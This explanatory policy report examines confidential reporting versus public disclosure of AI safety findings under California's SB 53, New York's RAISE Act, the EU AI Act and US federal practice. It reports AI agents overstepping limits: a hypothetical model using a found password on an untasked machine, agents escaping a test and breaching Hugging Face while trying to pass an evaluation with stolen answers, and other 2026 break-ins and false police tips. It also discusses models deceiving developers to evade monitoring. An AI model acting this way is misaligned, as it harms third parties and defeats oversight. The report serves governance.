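# Confidential reporting and mandatory publication of AI safety findings

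## Who is told about a safety finding, and under what protection

Companies that train general-purpose AI models often learn things about them that matter to outsiders. A test may show that a model can help plan a cyberattack, or a customer may discover that it deletes files nobody asked it to touch. Confidential reporting means passing such a finding to a chosen recipient, such as a government agency or another developer, who knows where it came from and must keep the source secret. Mandatory publication means the company must make the finding public. Aviation, software security and medicine have long used some mix of the two, and the European Union, California and New York now have laws requiring AI developers to report certain events to the authorities.

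People disagree about whether confidential reporting is compatible with mandatory publication. Developers may speak more freely to a recipient who keeps what they say confidential. But nobody else can check a finding that only the developer and an agency know about, and a developer that has told the agency may find it easier to argue that it owes the public nothing further.

### Kinds of finding

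A safety finding is anything someone learns about a model that bears on its risks. An invented case shows the main kinds. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes and runs software with little supervision. Testers ask it to repair a broken program. In 9 of 300 runs, it makes the repair and then uses a password it came across in a file to log in to a second machine, which was not part of the task. The second machine is a dummy in a sealed test environment, so the log-in affects nobody.

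At this point the developer has a test result. If the second machine had belonged to a real company, the log-in would have been an incident, an event in which a model or its safeguards fail with real effect, whether or not anyone is harmed. If the model had tried to log in to a real company's machine but the password had expired, that would have been a near miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. The same behaviour may also be a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can exploit, if an outsider can provoke it by planting a password and a few lines of instructions in a file the model is likely to read.

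*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main official definitions of an incident and finds that they differ on whether to count harm that could have happened but did not. The EU's AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, require actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes "near harm". California's law mostly requires harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. The nine log-ins meet neither the EU's definition nor California's.

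A reporting system that excludes harmless events may miss most of the evidence. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, so nobody knows whether AI failures follow a similar pattern.

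A useful security report on an AI agent (a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools) also reveals sensitive information. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what such a report needs to contain. Their list includes the agent's memory, permissions and message logs, and the tools it used. In the invented case, the logs would hold the password and the source code that the model was repairing, so the developer would have a legitimate reason to ask for protection before handing them over.

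### Confidential, anonymous, de-identified, privileged

The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it and must not pass that on. With an anonymous report, even the recipient does not know, and so may be unable to ask the sender questions. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of close calls from people who work in American aviation. According to the Institute of Medicine's study of medical error, *To Err Is Human* (2000), the system accepts no anonymous reports. Its staff ask the reporter for any missing details before storing the account without a name. An agency that received an anonymous letter about the nine log-ins could not ask the writer which machine the model had reached, or whether her managers knew.

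De-identifying a report means removing the details that would reveal the person or organisation concerned. The term describes the document, whereas confidentiality is a promise about how someone will handle it. Writers on AI often say "anonymised" instead, which can lead readers to confuse these reports with ones that were anonymous from the start.

A report is legally privileged if a court cannot normally force its holder to produce it in a lawsuit. An agency that has only promised confidentiality may still have to hand over a report if a court orders it to. In a survey by Harper and Helmreich, cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if their reports were privileged. The survey measured doctors' stated intentions, which may not carry over to companies. The Institute of Medicine favoured privilege for voluntary reports of near misses and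 minor errors, but thought it inappropriate where a patient had died or been seriously injured, because it believed the public has a right to know about unsafe conditions.

A safe harbour is a promise that a person or firm will face no punishment, or a lighter one, for what they report in the prescribed way. It does not require secrecy.

### Duties, readers and audiences

A law can require reports without making them public. The Institute of Medicine interviewed 13 American states that ran hospital reporting programmes and found that filing a report did not automatically lead to public release. Florida required hospitals to report but could not release anything that identified them. It published only a statewide summary, so patients choosing between hospitals could not learn what each had reported. By contrast, reporting to the AI Incident Database is voluntary, and its editors publish the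 reports they accept.

People also confuse notification with publication. Notification means telling the particular people or bodies that a finding affects, while publication makes it available to anyone. If the developer in the invented case phones two companies that already have early access to the model, it has notified them, but the finding is still unpublished. Posting a notice on a website that neither company reads would publish the finding without notifying anyone.

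Even careful work can easily blur the distinction between informing other institutions and informing the public. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has separate criteria for an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and the coverage of near misses, but a single criterion covers both "sharing incident information among institutions" and notifying the public. An authority could meet that criterion by exchanging reports only with other authorities.

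### One finding, five recipients

The nine log-ins could reach five sorts of recipient.

| Recipient | What it learns | When | What it can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected parties (the two companies with early access) | That the model may use passwords it finds, and how to prevent this | Ideally within days | Remove stored passwords, restrict the model or stop using it |
| Regulator | The developer's name, the test record and the planned fix | By a legal deadline, or when the developer chooses | Ask questions, compare firms, order changes if it has the power |
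| Other developers | The behaviour and the test that brought it out | When the developer decides to share | Run the same test on their own models |
| Neutral exchange | The full account, in confidence | When the developer decides to share | Remove names, look for patterns across firms, send out a warning |
| The public | Whatever the published account contains | Often at release, or once a fix exists | Check the developer's claims, avoid the product, question the regulator |

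Notifying the affected companies is the quickest way to prevent harm, but they learn only about their own exposure. Users also tend to complain to companies rather than regulators. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers took product problems to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time, so a regulator that waits for complaints may hear about few problems.

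A regulator can compel answers, but that power also makes people wary of talking to it. Wei and Heim add that an agency may prefer not to invite reports if it expects them to reflect badly on its record.

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes a collective action problem among developers, in which the first to share its failures harms its own reputation and cannot trust its competitors to follow. One remedy it proposes is "anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party", which is the neutral exchange in the table. Since the third party would do the anonymising, it would presumably know who had sent each report. A more precise term for this is confidential reporting followed by de-identification.

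Such an exchange has no power to make people act on its warnings. According to the Institute of Medicine, NASA's system had existed for 23 years by 2000 and had kept alerting the industry to problems with aircraft call signs, but no agency had found a permanent solution.

Only publication reaches people the developer did not think to tell, including researchers who might dispute the developer's explanation. It also reaches attackers, so software engineers commonly use an embargo, a fixed period in which they keep a flaw private while they prepare a fix.

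### Safety and accountability

People usually judge these routes by how well they serve safety and accountability. Safety here means that someone finds and fixes the fault and others learn from it, while accountability means that outsiders can check both the developer and the regulator.

The Institute of Medicine thought that learning from safety reports and holding organizations accountable were compatible in principle but hard to combine in practice. Wei and Heim, who reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States, likewise found that few systems pursue both, because a voluntary channel to a regulator will attract few reports if reporters expect a fine. But by accountability they mean only holding companies responsible for past harm through penalties or corrective measures, which a regulator could do in complete secrecy. Accountability in the wider sense also requires that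 outsiders can tell whether the regulator asked the right questions or let the developer off lightly, and they can't if the fine is secret.

Suppose the developer in the invented case warns its two customers, tells its competitors and retrains the model before release. Its safety response leaves little to criticise, but people who buy the finished product cannot know that the behaviour ever appeared, or whether retraining reduced it from 9 runs in 300 to two or to none.

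Safety findings can also fail to reach others who need them. The state hospital reporting programmes investigated individual events, and some states posted information online after taking official action against a hospital. But few combined their reports to look for general trends, and many told the Institute of Medicine that they lacked the resources. As a result, a hospital might never have heard about a weakness it shared with another.

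Protecting reporters can hinder safety. NASA's system removes identifying details, so an airline cannot pick out the reports that concern its own operations. To fill this gap, the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, set up a demonstration programme in 1997. Under it, employees' reports go to the airline and the regulator with the pilot and flight identified. A legal duty to report may also help safety. Kesari, in a 2023 study cited by Wei and Heim, found that requiring firms to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices.

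The same record can serve several purposes. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) places the uses of health care data on a continuum from licensing and legal liability to learning. Much of the dispute about private reporting is over who may use a record and for which of these purposes.

### Different detail for different recipients

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models give different recipients different versions of a report, an approach it calls differential disclosure. Government bodies would receive the fullest account, including how the developer trained the model and with what data and computing power. Other developers and independent experts would receive risk assessments, accounts of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards,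 without the commercially sensitive detail. Potentially damaging reports would omit the developer's name when sent to competitors and experts, but government bodies with good information security would still see it. To prevent free-riding, only developers that contributed information would receive any.

Under this scheme, a government agency would learn whose model made the nine log-ins and how the company trained it, while a rival company would learn that some model used a password it found, which test revealed this, and what seemed to stop the behavior.

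Kolt and colleagues admit that the line between versions is hard to draw. For example, a method for keeping a model within its task is a safeguard, which rivals should see, but it is also part of how the developer builds the model, which they should not. Readers may also guess the developer's identity from the evaluations described, especially if there are few companies at the frontier. A larger limitation, at least for accountability, is that the general public is not among the recipients. The independent experts come closest to representing the public, but they must keep what they learn secure, so they could not freely share their concerns with it. Regulators would learn much more about developers under the scheme, but outsiders would have almost no way to scrutinize the regulators.

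### Sharing information and reporting incidents

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share safety information about their most advanced models. The Forum has piloted the arrangement among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers vulnerabilities, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes.

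The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes information sharing from formal incident reporting to government, and both from incident response, the work of containing the damage. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting begins when an event meets defined criteria, runs from company to authority and is usually required by law. The Forum argues that near misses and other early warnings generally belong in voluntary channels, because broad reporting requirements would make serious reports harder to find among trivial ones and discourage companies from volunteering what they know. It also warns against making participation in information sharing trigger a duty to report.

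The distinction is sensible, and the Institute of Medicine divided hospital reports along a similar line a quarter of a century earlier. But the Institute also wanted the public to see the results of analysing individual serious cases. The Frontier Model Forum lists industry, researchers, government, regulators and oversight bodies as the actors in sharing and reporting, but not the public. Its members are the companies that a wider duty would bind. It says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements, but gives no figures that an outsider could check.

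Dixon and Frase, whose proposal Sidhu and colleagues discuss, would require companies to report every incident and near miss, whatever its severity. This would cost companies and agencies more, particularly if officials had to review each report by hand. But harms that look insignificant individually may be severe in aggregate, and an authority that hears only about the worst cases cannot add up the smaller ones. Even this rule might not cover the nine log-ins, because logging in to a dummy machine inside a sealed test is hardly a near miss. An authority would learn of them only if the law required developers to hand over test results, or if the developer chose to tell it.

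## What AI laws require to be reported privately and to be published

In September 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first American law on the safety of the most capable AI models. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, gives SB 53's effective date as 1 January 2026. The law requires developers to publish some information about the models they release and to report confidentially to a state agency on the models they keep for their own use. Developers must also report incidents to the state in confidence, but the law defines a reportable incident so narrowly that it may exclude the most widely discussed AI failure of 2026.

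### What California developers must publish

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. AGORA's archive of AI legislation includes the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

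A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework explains how the company tests for catastrophic risk, how it uses outside evaluators, how it guards unreleased models against theft, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

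The framework describes procedures, and findings appear in a transparency report, which the developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts in the report, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved.

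A catastrophic risk here is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

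The developer whose model used a stray password in 9 of 300 test runs would therefore have to publish something about those runs only if they formed part of its assessment of catastrophic risk, and a summary would be enough. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, possibly including a summary that concealed the log-ins, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

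Under SB 53, developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Developers decide for themselves what to redact and do not have to file the unredacted version with the state, so an official who doubted a redaction would first have to ask for the missing passage.

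### Models that never leave the building

A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to third parties. Giving the model to an outside organisation mainly for testing does not count. A company can therefore use a powerful new model internally for months without publishing anything about it.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments for released models, but not their assessments of internal use. A September 2026 explainer from the news broadcaster CNA described the law as requiring large companies to disclose their risk assessments to the public, which is true only of the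 summaries for released models.

The gap matters because the most capable models are usually the unreleased ones. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, they argue that transparency laws should focus less on release and more on what companies do with models the public cannot use. They also point out that if a company has to report only the risk assessments it carries out, and no law sets a minimum for them, it has an incentive to assess less so that it has less to report.

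### The four categories of critical safety incident

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
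- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Every category except deception requires actual harm. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law, however dangerous the model. A developer that lost control of a model for a week would not have to report that either, provided nobody was injured and the model had not deceived the developer.

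The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police rather than the Office of Emergency Services. The state's reporting form has to cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

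Members of the public can also report incidents. The agency must review the developers' reports, whereas it may choose whether to review the public's.

Under SB 53, large frontier developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish or report as required, make misleading statements, or break their own frameworks. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they fail to do so.

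### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its part voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena concluded that state law arguably would not have required it to report the breach.

Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply, and every part of its definition must be met. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's evaluation with stolen answers, which could amount to deceiving their developer. But they may just have used every means available, and public accounts at the time did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions. The exception for evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour probably does not apply, because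 OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in a controlled setting and, as far as the authors knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

They think the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Autonomous hacking ability makes the possible consequences of a model's actions more serious, but so do most improvements in capability, and this breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

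This reading of the statute was made within days of the disclosure, and a court might disagree with it. The authors' broader objection doesn't depend on how a court would rule. A developer often cannot know whether its model was being deceptive, or whether the event shows a greater danger to the public, until someone has investigated. SB 53 makes those conclusions a condition of reporting, although reports are meant to help officials reach them. Even if the breach did qualify, the state would be entitled to little more than a date and a short description. It would not necessarily learn how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether there had been earlier warnings.

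A definition that depends on deception may also be lenient towards developers that monitor their models badly. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already left the test environment. If so, the agents may have had little need to deceive anyone. At a company with better monitoring, the same agents might have had to hide their actions, and the company would then have had a stronger duty to report them.

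California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed that complaint on 16 November 2026. Its title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, neither of which requires him to show that the breach was a critical safety incident. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

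The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet tested these claims. Even if they are true, OpenAI may not have had to report any of the episodes, because SB 53 requires loss of control to be reported only when it kills or injures someone.

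Governor Gavin Newsom also appears to see a gap. On 18 September, in response to the recent hackings, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend the reportable incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). This suggests that he does not think existing law clearly covers the hackings. The state published its recommendations for new legislation on 18 November (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The recommendations do not change what developers must report until the Legislature acts on them.

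### What the state may pass on

The public cannot use a records request to obtain what developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, because SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature reasoned that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That justifies withholding some passages, particularly during an incident, but the exemption covers the whole report, has no expiry date, and does not require anyone to explain what is being withheld. SB 53 is stricter about published documents, where developers may redact only what they need to and must normally give reasons.

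The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may forward incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The list does not include other developers, companies affected by an incident, or foreign governments, though SB 53 leaves the developer free to tell any of them.

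The power to forward documents does not cover the quarterly assessments of internal use, which the agency must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find this kind of restriction confusing, because assessments of unreleased models may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and a state agency usually lacks the expertise and authority to act on it. Federal officials could do more with these assessments, but they might never see them.

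From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Reports to the Legislature are ordinarily public, so this will probably be the first official account of critical safety incidents that outsiders can read. It may contain little, because few companies train models on this scale and the definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of what goes wrong.

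### Whom an employee may tell

SB 53 also protects some employees who report concerns, but only if they report to certain people. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for giving information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, and it may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The law does not mention journalists, outside researchers or the public, so an engineer who sent the same document to the Attorney General and a newspaper would have this protection only for the disclosure to the Attorney General.

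"Covered" employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. Other staff, such as a salesperson who sees a worrying test result, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

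Employees who qualify have fairly strong protection. Once an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for independent, legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the reporter every month on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports each quarter, except where a report accuses one of them.

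Employees' reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests, just like the company's own. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General will produce an annual summary of the employees' reports, again de-identified and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, she signed an amending bill on 27 March 2026 that brought the transparency requirements closer to California's, reduced the penalties and delayed enforcement to 1 January 2027.

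The form will have the same four items as California's, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. Early accounts differ on when the 72 hours begin. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a law firm's briefing, counts them from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a broader rule, under which a developer must also report if it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. That would partly answer the objection that developers have to know too much before they report. A company that suspected its model of deception would have to report before it was sure, though it would still need grounds to believe that every part of the definition was met.

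New York is also creating an AI office within its Department of Financial Services. Fisher Phillips expects the office to register developers, charge them fees, issue regulations and publish annual reports on AI safety risks. The power to regulate could matter more than the deadline, because it might let officials ask for more detail than the short statement on the form provides.

Arnold and Llerena point out that Illinois's SB 315 uses California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word. Its coverage of the Hugging Face breach is therefore just as doubtful. They also use Illinois as an example when they complain that state agencies keep assessments of internal use confidential.

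### The European Union

The European Union's law gives its regulator considerably more information. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

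The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, sets fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory must make a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, whereas California's list would generally cover a breach only if it injured someone, caused enormous damage or involved deception.

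Signatories also give the AI Office a detailed safety and security report on each model. They publish summaries of that report and of their safety framework only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training data, but this is more useful to copyright holders than to people trying to judge whether the model is dangerous.

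These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Article 78 obliges officials to keep what they receive confidential, but Arnold and Llerena note that the article lets the Commission and member states exchange information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. American agencies might therefore learn about an American company's model from the Commission.

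| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Published by the developer | Safety framework; transparency report on each released model | Similar to California | Training data summary; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model report where necessary |
| Sent to an authority | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents; under the Code, full model reports |
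| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |

### The federal government

No federal statute requires AI developers in general to report dangerous model behaviour to the government or the public. CNA set out the laws that might apply in particular cases. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards. But a developer may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour found in a test if that behaviour affects no investors, consumers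 or personal data.

In October 2026 the White House tried to change this without waiting for Congress. On 4 October President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". That month Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

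No general reporting statute backed the demand. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, has said that it is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology. The task force has 120 days from its creation, until the beginning of February 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton wants "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between companies and the government. He also said that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", but MeriTalk's account of his plans does not mention publishing what companies report. If the reports stayed private, the public would have to take the government's oversight on trust.

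### Control incidents and near misses

On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The central term in the practices is a "control incident". *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's commentary in National Law Review, defines this as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. A control near miss is a close call that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk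 of a control incident.

This covers far more than state law because it does not require injury, deception or catastrophic risk. Hoefer notes that a control incident counts even if it affects no one outside the developer. The nine log-ins would probably qualify if using a stray password to enter a machine outside the task is "significant", even though the machine was a dummy. The Hugging Face breach appears to qualify easily.

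"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker directed. If an outsider had planted the password in a file with instructions to use it, the log-in would not be a control incident, even though the model would have behaved in much the same way. A model that departs from its task unprompted may need different repairs from one that an attacker has manipulated. A developer may have to examine its logs closely to learn which occurred.

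Under the practices, developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' response teams. They should also make any legally required reports to CISA and law enforcement. After that, they may voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to specialist AI centres at NIST and the NSA.

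Published accounts disagree about the final practice, which covers informing the public. National Law Review describes it as sharing publicly "when and where required", which would add nothing to existing duties. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes it as sharing details with the public where appropriate, as early as feasible. This version would encourage publication, although the developer would presumably decide what is appropriate. Under either version, a company can follow the advice without publishing a given incident.

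The reference to legal duties towards CISA currently has little effect on private AI companies, because only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Others can report voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect what they submit from disclosure. A rule under a 2022 law would require companies in critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred. The rule was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and its final text will determine which companies it covers.

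Voluntary practices may still acquire some legal force. National Law Review expects courts to use them as a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. The practices include preserving logs, model weights and records of the agent's reasoning, all of which could later become evidence, but they do not address legal privilege. The commentary therefore advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve whatever protection is available. This would improve a developer's chance of keeping the records out of court.

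### Bills in Congress

One federal bill would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA. The bill would fill the most obvious gap in the state laws by making an attempt to evade oversight reportable before it hurt anyone. A Senate proposal would instead create a duty of care under which the Secretary of Commerce could seek evidence that companies were taking precautions against harm. The government could then examine a company's safety practices without waiting for an incident, but giving evidence to the Secretary would not by itself inform the public.

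Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would expand incident reporting and displace only those state AI laws that are less stringent than its own rules. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which may improve the bill's prospects, but it will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

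A federal rule that leaves stricter state laws in force would be easy to apply to deadlines. A federal limit of five days, for example, would override California's 15 days but not New York's 72 hours. Deciding which law is stricter is much harder when one requires companies to report many incidents confidentially and the other requires them to publish a little about every model they release. A broad federal duty to report confidentially might displace a state's narrower duty to publish if Congress compared the laws as a whole, but the state's duty would survive if Congress compared them duty by duty.

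California's SB 53 allows federal rules to replace its incident reporting requirements even if Congress doesn't preempt any state law. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, which, according to AGORA's text of SB 53, need not require reporting to California. Because guidance documents are eligible, even a voluntary federal scheme might qualify, and a developer that opted in and then failed to meet it would be breaking California law. Developers would still have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports, but they could send their incident reports only to the federal government. The state's annual summary could then omit those incidents, because it covers only incidents that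 the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed.

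## How the AI incidents of 2026 became known

Between July and November 2026, the public learned of about a dozen cases in which AI agents had broken into, misused or probed other people's computer systems. Nearly all happened while a company was training or testing a model, so there were no customers to complain. In many cases, as with the Hugging Face breach, it is doubtful that the law required a report. How each case became public is therefore some evidence of what developers disclose when the choice is largely theirs.

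In the table, a dash means that the accounts cited give no date.

| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Affected party told | A government told | Published | Who published first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July, though Hugging Face had already noticed | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July | Hugging Face, without knowing whose agents they were |
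| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the portal is the government's) | 24 September | The Australian prime minister |
| OpenAI agents take over pages of a German wiki | By June | — | — | — | By 7 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | — | July | By 30 July | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
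| Anthropic model breaks into outside systems | January | August | By September | — | September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | — | — | — | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model submits US visa forms | — | — | — | — | October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model targets a software maintainer during a UK AI Security Institute test | Summer | — | — | The institute, a state body, ran the test | 23 October | Anthropic |
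| Google model breaks into three companies | May | — | — | — | 18 September | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| Trajectory Labs' agents probe Epoch AI's website | 20 October | — | Epoch AI noticed them itself | — | By 16 November | Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs |

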